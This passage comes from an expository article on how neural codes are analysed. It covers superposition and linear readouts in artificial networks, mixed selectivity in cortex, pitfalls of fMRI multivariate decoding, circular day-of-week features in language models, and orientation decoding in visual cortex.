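This is about 89% when each feature is active one time in ten and about 99% when each is active one time in a hundred. By symmetry, a rectifier applied to −h recovers f₂ equally well.

Superposition therefore reduces error when features are rare. With p = 0.1, the total squared error for both features is 0.02, compared with 0.09 if the unit stored only f₁ and the decoder always output the average for f₂.

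A low score for a linear readout is thus weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature. But the limit of one half applies to estimating the feature's value, not to classifying inputs. At p = 0.1, a linear classifier with the rule "f₁ is active if h exceeds 0.5" is right for 99% of inputs. This accuracy overstates how well the rule detects f₁, because always answering "inactive" would be right for 90% of inputs, and the rule misses one in ten of the inputs in which f₁ is active.

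No decoder can correct those misses, because h is 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are. The same problem occurs with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, one of the arrangements Elhage and colleagues observed. If feature values are never negative and only one feature is active, a rectified readout recovers its value exactly. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and h is the same as when none are active.

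### How wide a layer must be

With more features, the width a layer needs depends on the decoder and on k, the number of features active at once. The expressions below omit constants that depend on the permitted error.

| Decoder | Guarantee | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout per feature | Small error for every combination of k active features | k² log d |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery for every combination of k active features | k log(d/k) |

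Garg and colleagues proved the result for linear readouts. They also proved that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) · log(d/k) for any feature directions and readout weights, so no choice of these can do much better. The result for sparse optimisation comes from *compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from few measurements. Among the feature values that reproduce h exactly, a typical decoder searches for those with the smallest sum of absolute values. It must solve this problem separately for each input, and it requires access to W. W must also have suitable properties, which random directions usually have.

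Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the interference from k active features all has the same sign and adds up to about k/√m, so m must grow in proportion to k² to keep the error constant. If the signs vary at random, much of the interference cancels, leaving about √(k/m), so m only needs to grow in proportion to k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analyses the more favourable case, in which the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance. A linear readout then succeeds with high probability at a width of about k log d, where k is the number of active features and d is the total number of features. Suppose ten of 100,000 features are active, there is no noise, and every estimate must be within 0.5 of the true value. Vompa's formula gives about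 1,350 dimensions for a 99% chance of success. A simple way to guarantee the same accuracy for every possible set of ten features is to keep all overlaps between directions below 0.05. By a similar calculation, about 22,000 dimensions are enough for random directions to meet this condition with 99% probability. Fewer dimensions may be enough in both cases, because these calculations give sufficient widths, not minimum ones.

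Garg and colleagues also found that adding a constant and a nonlinear function to each linear readout hardly reduces the width needed in the worst case. A rectifier could still raise the explained variance from 50% to 89% in the two-feature example because that figure is an average over inputs in which the features rarely coincide. A worst-case guarantee, however, fails if even one combination of features can't be recovered.

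These results describe what a well-designed code can achieve, and training may produce a worse one. In toy models, at least, the codes that training produces seem to be related to well-designed ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the width at which trained models represent all their features increases with the average number of active features, following the scaling known from compressed sensing. In a large trained network, researchers don't know the features or their directions, so they have to estimate both with methods such as sparse autoencoders.

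### Distributed codes and polysemantic units

A distributed code can exist without superposition, and so can a *polysemantic unit*, which responds to several unrelated features. Suppose that a layer has two units and two unrelated features, and that each feature initially affects only its own unit. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees gives:

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Feature 1 now has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 the direction (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature is spread over both units, so the code is distributed, and each unit responds to both features, so both units are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, and there are as many dimensions as features. A linear readout recovers both features exactly, since f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

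The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes a similar situation in the brain. Researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys while they judged either the colour or the motion of the same stimuli. Single neurons mixed signals about colour, motion and the monkey's choice, but these signals could be separated in the activity of the whole population.

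A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units, so some of its units must respond to more than one feature. But finding such units is not enough to show that a layer is in superposition.

Polysemantic units also have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough units for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for several features, and training could preserve this arrangement. The labels researchers give to units are also unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most strongly activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activated trained units. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Cammarata argues in *Neural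 Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image classifier InceptionV1, one of the best-known examples.

In an older sense, "superposition" means that a code's pattern for "A and B" is the sum of its patterns for A and B. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace this usage to Smolensky (1990). They tested for this additivity in an image network and found that the sum of its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball was close to its vector for a picture containing both. The equation h = Wf assumes the same additivity, but a code can be additive without having more features than dimensions, as in the rotated code with two units and two features.

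### Mixed selectivity in cortex

Neuroscientists use the term *mixed selectivity* for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti et al. (2013) coined the term to describe neurons in prefrontal cortex during a complex task. Both Rigotti et al. and Fusi et al. (2016) focused mainly on nonlinear mixing, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

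Suppose an animal must press the left button for red circles and black squares, and the right button for red squares and black circles. Neuron a responds with 1 to red and 0 to black, and neuron b responds with 1 to circles and 0 to squares. The left-button stimuli then evoke (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the right-button stimuli evoke (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs add up to (1, 1), so any weighted sum of the two neurons has the same total over each pair. The weighted sum therefore cannot exceed a threshold for both stimuli in one pair and stay below it for both in the other.

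A neuron that responds with a + b mixes the variables linearly and would not help, because a linear readout can already compute that sum from a and b. A neuron that responds only to red circles mixes them nonlinearly, with the response ab. This third neuron adds a dimension to the population's activity, and a linear readout can now compute a + b − 2ab, which is 0 for the left-button stimuli and 1 for the right-button stimuli. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues describe this added dimensionality as the advantage of nonlinear mixing, because linear classifiers can read a high-dimensional code in many different ways.

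Mixed selectivity thus uses more dimensions than there are variables, whereas a layer in superposition uses fewer dimensions than it has features. In the button task, the neurons use three dimensions for two variables, which is still one dimension per feature if "red circle" counts as a third feature.

Mixing can also make it harder to recover each stimulus separately. Shi and colleagues discuss Orhan and Ma (2015), who modelled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. In these models, mixing impaired recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that depend on some function of the stimuli, as the button task does, more than tasks that require each stimulus on its own.

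The largest recent study is *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* by Posani, Wang and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. They analysed recordings of more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of mouse cortex during one task. Neurons in different regions had different kinds of selectivity, but within regions, distinct groups of specialised neurons were rare and found only in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere the responses were diverse, and linear readouts could separate the experimental conditions in nearly every possible way. According to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a statement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, the variables are hard to decode from an individual neuron and become decodable only from populations.

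Other recordings suggest that nonlinear mixing is less common. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited amounts in two areas linked to complex tasks, with more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex. The results may depend on the task and the statistical test.

Mixed selectivity can also arise without pressure to save space. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a *reservoir*, a network with fixed random connections among its units, and 99.9% of the 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity. Posani and colleagues' results are good evidence that labels for single neurons miss much of the code, but are therefore not evidence of superposition. Their study compared a modest number of task variables with thousands of neurons and did not test whether a population held more features than it had neurons.

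### Mixing by the scanner and mixing by the network

A voxel and a polysemantic unit can both respond to faces and houses, but the scanner mixes the signals in the voxel, whereas the network itself mixes them in the unit. Suppose that a voxel contains two neurons, one responding only to faces and the other only to houses. The voxel responds to both because the scanner adds the neurons' activity together, but other neurons can still receive the two signals separately. When a unit in an artificial network has the value f₁ − f₂, it passes only that mixed value to the next layer.

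The relation can be written in the same notation. If the neurons in a region have activity a = Wf, and the scanner adds up the neurons in each voxel, it records

x = Pa = PWf

where each row of P contains the weights of the neurons in one voxel. This leaves out noise and the delay of the blood response. Even if the columns of W are at right angles, the columns of PW may overlap. An analyst who sees only x cannot tell whether the overlap comes from the scanner or from the neurons.

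Voxels in the fusiform face area, for example, respond to several kinds of picture, which could mean that individual neurons do too, or that different neurons respond to different kinds. Van Dyck and colleagues found separate clusters there, which they interpret as a sign that different groups of neurons encode different dimensions. Each of their voxels still pools many neurons, so there may be further separation, or further mixing, at a finer scale.

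This weakens the analogy between a region of voxels and a layer of units. A better scanner can reduce the mixing in voxels, but a layer in superposition stays mixed even when software records every unit exactly. Compressed sensing does not help with voxels, because two neurons that contribute equally to the same voxel have identical columns in P and no decoder can tell them apart. Feature directions in a network can overlap and still be different enough to separate.

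Pooling by the instrument can also make some information easier to decode while reducing other information. *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* compared electrical signals at several spatial scales in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Pooling slow signals over distances of up to several millimetres improved the decoding of coarse categories such as faces. Pooling faster signals reduced information about a face's species, view and identity. A comparison between fMRI and an artificial network may therefore favour coarse categories because voxels preserve them better. Units in a language model have no equivalent spatial scale, so lessons about voxel size do not apply to them.

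A neuron is more like a unit in a neural network than an fMRI voxel is, because neurons and units both send signals to other parts of their network. Electrode recordings are therefore better suited than fMRI for testing whether the brain uses superposition, although they capture only a small sample of the neurons in a region.

### Evidence for superposition in the brain

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for evidence of superposition in recordings from both kinds of system. They reasoned that if features are in superposition, some directions that combine several neurons should be easier to interpret than single neurons.

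They grouped images by the activity each evoked and treated the centre of each group as a direction. For each neuron and each direction, they took the images that activated it most strongly and measured how similar these looked. In a related test, a model had to pick which of two new images belonged with these. The similarity scores came from an image network instead of human judges. The network was a rough substitute, because its agreement with human choices reached at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

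Klindt and colleagues applied the method to responses from 449 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex to 1,379 images, and to responses from 159 neurons in a macaque face area to 2,100 pictures of faces. In both datasets, the directions were more interpretable than individual neurons or sites. Some directions in the first dataset corresponded to faces, round objects or keyboard keys. In human fMRI data, the directions were also more interpretable than single voxels, and they matched better between people and between scanning sessions.

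These results are consistent with superposition, but they support a distributed code more directly. The rotated code with two features and two units has no superposition, yet combinations of its units are also easier to interpret than the units themselves. To demonstrate superposition, Klindt and colleagues would have had to recover more features than units. Their main analysis of an image classifier used 256 directions for 256 units. Using 512 directions gave similar interpretability, but they did not show that a single decoder could recover the values of 512 separate features.

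Klindt and colleagues report that directions also had an advantage over single units in image networks with untrained weights. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the images, the architecture or the method rather than from learning. The method may favour directions, because it constructs them from groups of images with similar activity, and visually similar images often evoke similar activity. The fMRI results are the least informative about superposition, because each voxel already combines the activity of many neurons.

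Superposition is harder to establish in the brain because researchers record only some of the neurons. A recording of 449 sites could carry information about more than 449 features even if the full population had a separate dimension for each feature, because the unrecorded neurons would supply the missing dimensions. In an artificial network, researchers can count the units in a layer, so they know how many dimensions it has, although the number of features remains uncertain.

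The toy models also assume that each feature has one fixed direction, which may not be true of neurons. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi et al., 2026) reports that face-selective cells in macaques began with a code suited to detecting faces and then switched together, within a single response, to one suited to telling individual faces apart. Averaging over the whole response would combine the two codes, and could make their directions appear to overlap even if the brain used them at different times.

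## Whether a multivariate result shows a multidimensional code

In many fMRI studies, as in the earlier two-voxel example, a classifier succeeds where a region's average shows no difference. This does not show that the region has a multidimensional code, in which several quantities vary separately and the average misses them. Davis, LaRocque and colleagues found this using simulations in *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?* (2014). The two analyses can also disagree, even for a single voxel, because classification accuracy ignores the direction of an effect.

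### Four voxels and one variable

Suppose four voxels follow a single variable s with gains of 1, −1, 2 and −2, where a voxel's gain is the change in its response when s rises by 1. Their noiseless responses, relative to a baseline, are as follows.

| s | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
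| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The average is 0 for every value of s. Multiplying each voxel's response by its gain and adding the results gives 10 × s, so dividing by 10 recovers s. If s is −1 in condition A and 1 in condition B, and each voxel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, the best classifier is right on 85% of trials, compared with 75% for the best single voxel.

The code nevertheless has only one dimension. A code's dimension here means the dimension of the smallest flat subspace (a line, a plane and so on) that contains all its noiseless patterns. Every pattern in the table is a multiple of (1, −1, 2, −2), so they lie on one line. The region average is also a linear readout. Its weights are equal, so it measures activity along (1, 1, 1, 1). The average never changes because this direction is at right angles to the line.

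### Variation between people, voxels and trials

Davis and colleagues separated three sources of variation. People differ in how strongly a region responds overall, voxels within a person differ in their gains, and responses vary from trial to trial. In a simplified form, the response of voxel v in person i on trial t is:

xᵢᵥₜ = (μ + uᵢ + gᵢᵥ) · sₜ + eᵢᵥₜ

Here μ is the average effect in the population, uᵢ is the person's deviation from it, gᵢᵥ is the voxel's further deviation, and eᵢᵥₜ is the trial noise. Every voxel's response depends on the same variable s, so each person's code has one dimension.

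Averaging over many voxels removes most of g, so a group test on region averages compares μ with the spread of u between people. The accuracy of a classifier trained on one person's data depends instead on the sum of the squared gains relative to the trial noise. Differences between voxels increase this sum even if the person's average effect is zero. In *fMRI: Can MVPA Really Help Crack The Neural Code?*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic quotes the study's finding that MVPA is sensitive to such differences even when all the gains come from the same "unidimensional distribution".

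According to Davis and colleagues, many common MVPA tests also remove the effect of variation between people. The 2001 study's correlation method does this because a correlation ignores each pattern's mean across voxels. When a classifier succeeds but the average response shows no difference, the result may therefore show only that an effect varies across voxels, which most fMRI studies already assume. Pamplona and colleagues offer this explanation for the results of their finger study, along with high variability between people.

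Decoding can also help by reducing noise across trials. Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, scanned 27 people in six sessions each while they named the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. Decoding measured stable differences between people more precisely than region averages did. Freund and colleagues traced this to the decoder finding directions along which activity varies little from trial to trial.

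They also object that the 2014 simulations covered a very restricted case, in which people differed only in the uniform activation of a region. Real people also differ in their fine patterns, so the simulations are a poor guide to how large the gap between the two analyses will be in practice. But the inference still fails, because one counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Testing for a second dimension

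A comparison of two conditions can reveal at most one dimension, because two mean patterns lie on a line. With k conditions, the means span at most k − 1 dimensions.

Suppose that in another region, voxels 1 and 2 follow s while voxels 3 and 4 follow a second variable r, so the pattern is (s, −s, 2r, −2r). This code has two dimensions. But if both variables are −1 in condition A and 1 in condition B, the two patterns are identical to those of the one-dimensional region. A third condition with s = 1 and r = −1 distinguishes the regions, because it gives (1, −1, −2, 2), which is not on the line through the first two patterns.

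The analyst therefore needs a hypothesis about which variables the region encodes, and an experiment that varies them separately. The analyst can then fit models with one and two directions, and check whether the second direction improves predictions of held-out data. Held-out data are necessary because noise moves almost any three measured patterns off a line. Davis and colleagues recommend encoding models, classifier-based tests of dimensionality, and multidimensional scaling, which arranges the conditions on a map according to the distances between their patterns.

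Response patterns can span two dimensions even when only one variable, s, changes. If one voxel's response equals s and another's equals s², for example, the patterns lie on a parabola, which spans two dimensions.

### The sign of an effect in a group test

Suppose that an experiment measures one voxel in each of ten people. In five of them, the response to condition A exceeds the response to B by one standard deviation of the trial noise, and in the other five the difference is reversed. The average difference is zero, so a group test on signed differences finds nothing. But a classifier trained separately on each person can reach 69% accuracy in all ten, because it learns which way the difference goes in that person. For a difference Δ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the best possible accuracy is:

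accuracy = Φ(|Δ| / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The absolute value discards the sign.

Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2017), in *What's in a pattern?*, call a group test "directional" if it keeps the sign of each person's effect and "non-directional" if it does not. They point out that either kind of test can be used with one voxel or many. A directional multivariate test detects a pattern of differences that people share, whereas a non-directional one can give a positive result even if each person has a different pattern. Most MVPA studies switched to non-directional tests without discussing the change.

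They ran both kinds of test on scans of 20 people who had listened to human voices and other sounds, using searchlights of 27 voxels, to see how much the choice of test matters. The directional test found 1,376 significant voxels and the non-directional test found 1,331, but only 658 were significant in both. Classifiers gave a similar result, with 271 and 441 significant voxels and an overlap of 147.

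A directional test can find effects that the other test misses, because a difference too weak to detect in any one person may be detectable across the group if it has the same sign in everyone. The partial overlap between the two analyses probably exaggerates their disagreement, since a voxel just above the threshold in one and just below it in the other counts as a difference. Imperfect alignment between people's brains may also have hidden some shared patterns. The strongest effects in both analyses were in regions where people shared a pattern.

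### Confounds that no longer cancel

Experimenters often control for unwanted differences between conditions by balancing them across people. This works for signed averages, but Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that it can fail for decoding accuracies.

Neuroskeptic's *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?* gives an example of this problem in which people imagine apples in one condition and bananas in the other. Some find apples easier to imagine, and others bananas. The tasks are equally hard on average, so a region that responds to effort shows no average difference between them. But within each person one task takes more effort, so a classifier can identify the task from the region's activity. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the region represents kinds of fruit.

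Todd and colleagues found such a case in real data. Their participants applied two task rules that were equally difficult on average, and MVPA identified the rule from activity in several brain areas. The effect disappeared when they controlled for each person's reaction times, their measure of difficulty.

The size of the problem varies between studies. In a 2014 comment, Woolgar, Golland and Bode agreed that directionless statistics make MVPA more sensitive to confounds within individuals, but found that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding in their own data. Controlling for reaction time can remove a real effect if the way a person represents a rule influences how quickly they apply it.

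### What a t test on accuracies tests

Researchers commonly compute one accuracy per person and use a t test to check whether the mean exceeds chance, for example 50%. If it does, they conclude that the effect is typical of the population. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) argues that this conclusion does not follow.

Noise can push a measured accuracy below 50%, but the true accuracy cannot be below 50%, because information cannot be negative. (An exception is a classifier trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another, where the relation may be reversed.) If nobody's true accuracy is below 50%, the population mean can equal 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is exactly 50%. The null hypothesis of the t test is therefore that the region carries no information in anyone, and a significant result shows only that it carries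 information in some people.

If a tenth of people have a true accuracy of 90% and the rest have 50%, the mean is 54%. A study of 100 people would usually find this mean significantly above 50%, although nine people in ten lack the effect. Allefeld and colleagues also simulated populations whose average pattern difference was zero. The more people differed from each other, the more often the t test on accuracies was significant, and this tendency was stronger with ten voxels than with one. In an ordinary test on signed differences, variation between people makes an effect harder to detect.

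They propose estimating *prevalence*, the proportion γ of people who have the effect. Their test uses the lowest accuracy among the N people in the sample. Let p be the probability that a person without the effect would reach that accuracy by chance. The analyst can then reject a prevalence of γ or less at the 5% level if:

[(1 − γ) · p + γ]ᴺ ≤ 0.05

With 12 people, the analyst can conclude that more than half the population has the effect if p is at most 0.56. The threshold can be this high because, if half the population lacked the effect, the lowest of 12 accuracies would usually have a p above 0.56. The strongest conclusion 12 people can support is that more than 78% of the population has the effect, however high their accuracies.

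Finding an effect in many people does not show that they share a pattern. A classifier trained on some people and tested on others would show this if it succeeded, but it often fails because fine patterns do not line up between brains.

### Six differences between the two frameworks

In *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, Hebart and Baker (2017) trace much of the confusion to mixing two frameworks, and they list six differences between them.

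| | Classical univariate analysis | Typical decoding analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels | Separate or averaged | Combined with individual weights |
| Signs of responses within a region | Assumed to be the same | May differ |
| Sign of the effect in the group test | Kept | Discarded |
| Model | Predicts activity from the condition | Predicts the condition from activity |
| Evaluation | Estimates from all the data | Predictions for held-out data |
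| Quantity of interest | Activation | Information |

These six differences are largely independent, so researchers can combine voxels without discarding the sign, as Gilron and colleagues did. When a decoding analysis succeeds and a univariate analysis fails, any of the six could be responsible.

The last row affects what counts as a representation. Hebart and Baker imagine a region that is active at all times except when the person sees an object. Judged by its activation, the region represents anything but objects, even though the information it carries makes it an excellent indicator of them.

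They also distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. In a 2006 competition to predict people's ratings of film scenes from their brain scans, the winners were data scientists who said they knew little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier used were in places such as the fluid-filled ventricles. Their predictions may have relied on head movements and other bodily signals, which was acceptable in the competition but would be misleading in a study of brain function.

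### Many units and one direction

The four-voxel example applies directly to artificial networks. In the language model Llama 3 8B, layers pass on activation vectors with 4,096 entries. A feature whose direction has no zero entries changes all 4,096 units, but the activity moves along a single line. The number of units involved depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the axes could place the whole effect in one coordinate without changing the dimension of the code.

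A linear probe for two classes always finds a single direction, even if it has thousands of weights. High accuracy shows that this direction separates the classes, but does not show whether the feature requires more dimensions.

### Circular features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Their best-known example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in order around a circle. If the days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the horizontal coordinates are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. That axis alone cannot distinguish the days in each pair. Other axes may separate all seven days, but none preserves their circular order.

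Needing a plane is not enough to make something a single two-dimensional feature, because two unrelated features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and breeds of dog an example of parts that are never active together. They measure how close a set of points comes to each case:

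- The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. A value near zero means that the feature splits into independent parts.
- The *mixture index* is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A high value suggests that the feature is a mixture of parts that are not active together.

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. A circle meets both conditions because its coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated and no narrow band contains most of its points.

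Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions, to find candidates. They grouped similar directions from the small language model GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and applied the tests to each cluster's contribution to the activity. The clusters for days of the week, months, and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Each circle's radius varies with the strength of the response, so they suggest the full shape is closer to a cone.

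These tests describe the shape of the activity but cannot show that a model uses that shape. Engels and colleagues therefore asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions correctly, and Llama answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

They then intervened in the two larger models. They trained a linear probe to map the five main directions of variation to positions on a circle, moved the activation vector to the position of a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a question about the other day.

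The probe was trained to produce a circle, and a linear map from five dimensions has considerable freedom to place seven points near a circle. A further experiment is more convincing because it used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without day labels. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening in this plane shifted the model's preference towards the new answer by 2.01 on its internal scoring scale, compared with 2.58 when intervening with the probe trained on that layer.

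### A ring or seven separate states

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" moved the activity slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

Moving the activity around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer made the later layers change little near each day and rapidly between days. Times of day shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane, along a direction from "early" to "late", moved the prediction by one to two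 hours.

Seven separate states on a circle still need two dimensions, so this does not overturn the claim about dimension, but it does undermine the assumption that every point on a fitted curve has a meaning. However, weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested continuous concepts such as colour. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations. The interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are therefore evidence about those models and tasks, and do not show that every circle has a function.

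### Pooling over seeds and models

Researchers often train the same network several times from different random starting weights (seeds) and report a probe's average accuracy. This average has the same weaknesses as an average over people. An average of 60% over ten networks could come from 60% in each, or from 100% in two and 50% in the other eight. Reporting each network's accuracy separately solves this problem, and large test sets can make each accuracy very precise, but the number of networks still limits the conclusion. By the prevalence formula, even a clear effect in all ten networks supports only the claim that more than 74% of seeds would produce it.

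Accuracy also doesn't show whether the networks encode a feature in the same way. One network might use a single direction and another a curve, and a probe could succeed in both. Confounds can also differ in sign between networks. Suppose that French sentences are harder to process than English ones for half the networks, and easier by the same amount for the other half. The two languages are then equally difficult on average across networks, but a probe could still identify the language in every network from activity that reflects difficulty.

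Researchers can compare a feature's direction across seeds by fitting a linear map between two networks' activation vectors, using separate inputs and no language labels, and then applying the first network's probe to the second. If the probe still works, the networks share a direction for the feature, up to the linear map. If its accuracy falls well below chance, the direction is reversed, which training a separate probe on each network would hide. Comparing the signs of probe weights across seeds does not help, because unit 5 in one network does not correspond to unit 5 in another.

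## Where the decoded signal comes from

A classifier that identifies a stimulus from brain activity does not reveal which difference in the activity it used. Researchers have studied this problem closely in primary visual cortex (V1) because electrode recordings in animals had already shown how neurons there encode the orientation of edges.

### Columns narrower than a voxel

Many V1 neurons respond most strongly to edges of one orientation. Neurons with the same preference form columns through the depth of the cortex, and neighbouring columns usually prefer similar orientations. In humans, this arrangement repeats about every 2 millimetres (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018, *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*). A voxel 3 millimetres wide should therefore contain columns of every preference and respond about equally to all orientations.

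In 2005, two groups nevertheless decoded orientation with conventional fMRI. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people gratings (striped patterns) in eight orientations. They trained a linear classifier on 400 voxels, each 3 millimetres wide, from V1 and the neighbouring area V2. Its root mean square error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees between people, compared with 53 degrees for guessing. For two of the people, the classifier did almost as well on recordings made 31 and 40 days after the training data.

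In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, Haynes and Rees (2005) used gratings tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The average response of V1 did not differ between the two. From a single two-second measurement, they could identify the grating about 60% of the time using the best voxel, and about 80% of the time using 20 to 50 voxels together.

Both groups suggested that voxels sample the columns unevenly. Suppose a voxel contains 20 columns, of which 11 prefer the left tilt and 9 the right, and each column responds with 3 to its preferred tilt and 1 to the other. The voxel's total response is then 42 to the left tilt and 38 to the right. A classifier can combine many such small biases. Kamitani and Tong added that unevenly distributed blood vessels could have the same effect even if the columns were perfectly regular. Simulations by both groups confirmed that irregular columns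 could produce large enough biases.

If this explanation were right, MVPA could detect neural structure finer than a voxel. Pratte et al. (2016) point out that whether it is right affects what kinds of information researchers can expect to find in fMRI patterns generally.

Kamitani and Tong also tested a simpler explanation, that the classifier was reading an image of the grating projected onto the cortex. They found that a linear classifier could not identify the orientation from the pixels of the gratings, because the position of the stripes varied at random. It succeeded only after simulated neurons with nonlinear orientation filters had processed the pixels.

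The other possibility was a preference for *radial* orientations, which point towards the centre of gaze. Kamitani and Tong divided the voxels into 16 groups by the direction from the centre of gaze to the part of the visual field they respond to. They then equalised each group's mean response across trials. The average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so they concluded that most of the information was local.

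This check may have left much of a radial signal in the data, because voxels differ in how strongly they respond. If two voxels in a group follow the same signal s with gains of 1 and 3, subtracting their mean leaves −s and s, and a classifier can still recover the orientation from those values.

### A coarse map of orientation

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) found in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* that a preference for radial orientations, which point towards the centre of gaze, could account for most of the decoding. They showed three people a grating that rotated through 16 orientations within a ring around the centre of gaze. Voxels that respond to the area directly above or below the centre tended to prefer vertical stripes, and those that respond to the areas on either side tended to prefer horizontal ones. This map of preferences covers the part of V1 that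 responds to the ring, so a classifier could use it to distinguish orientations without any contribution from the columns.

To test whether the map was enough for decoding, Freeman and colleagues grouped voxels by the direction they respond to and averaged the activity within each group. A classifier could still identify the orientation well above chance, even with very few groups. When they grouped the voxels at random, accuracy fell to chance.

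They also tested whether decoding depended on the map of directions. In a separate session, they measured which direction each voxel responded to, then removed the matching component from its response to the gratings. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Removing a randomly chosen component instead lowered it only to 43%. The 20% accuracy that remained was within the range they expected from imperfect removal, which they estimated by using one session's map to remove the map from another session.

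Earlier studies used spatial filters to test whether the orientation signal decoded from V1 has a fine-scale or a coarse source. Smoothing the data made orientation harder to decode, while removing the coarse variation left accuracy well above chance, and both results seemed to point to a fine-scale source. Freeman and colleagues applied the same filters to recordings made while people watched a pattern move around the centre of gaze. V1 encodes position in a coarse map that does not depend on orientation columns, yet the filters affected position decoding in almost the same way. A coarse map also produces fine variation in the voxels, partly because the cortex is folded, so the filters cannot show which source the orientation signal has.

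### The edge of the stimulus window

A preference for radial orientations could come from the neurons or from the stimulus. Freeman and colleagues suspected that the edges of the ring produced it, so they repeated the experiment with the edges blurred over 5 degrees of visual angle. The map was less clear but remained, and they concluded that the edges did not explain it.

Seven years later, Roth, Heeger and Merriam showed that this control was inadequate, because the effect does not require a visible edge. Any change in contrast adds new components to a grating. An unlimited grating has one orientation and one *spatial frequency*, the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle. If the grating and the window are both sine waves, their product is:

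cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b)

Suppose the grating has a frequency of 1 and the contrast of the window varies with a frequency of 0.2. If both vary in the same direction, their product contains the frequencies 0.8 and 1.2. If they vary at right angles, both components have a frequency of √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, and differ from the grating's orientation by about 11 degrees. Neurons tuned to a frequency of 1 respond more strongly in the second case, even if they have no preferred orientation as a group.

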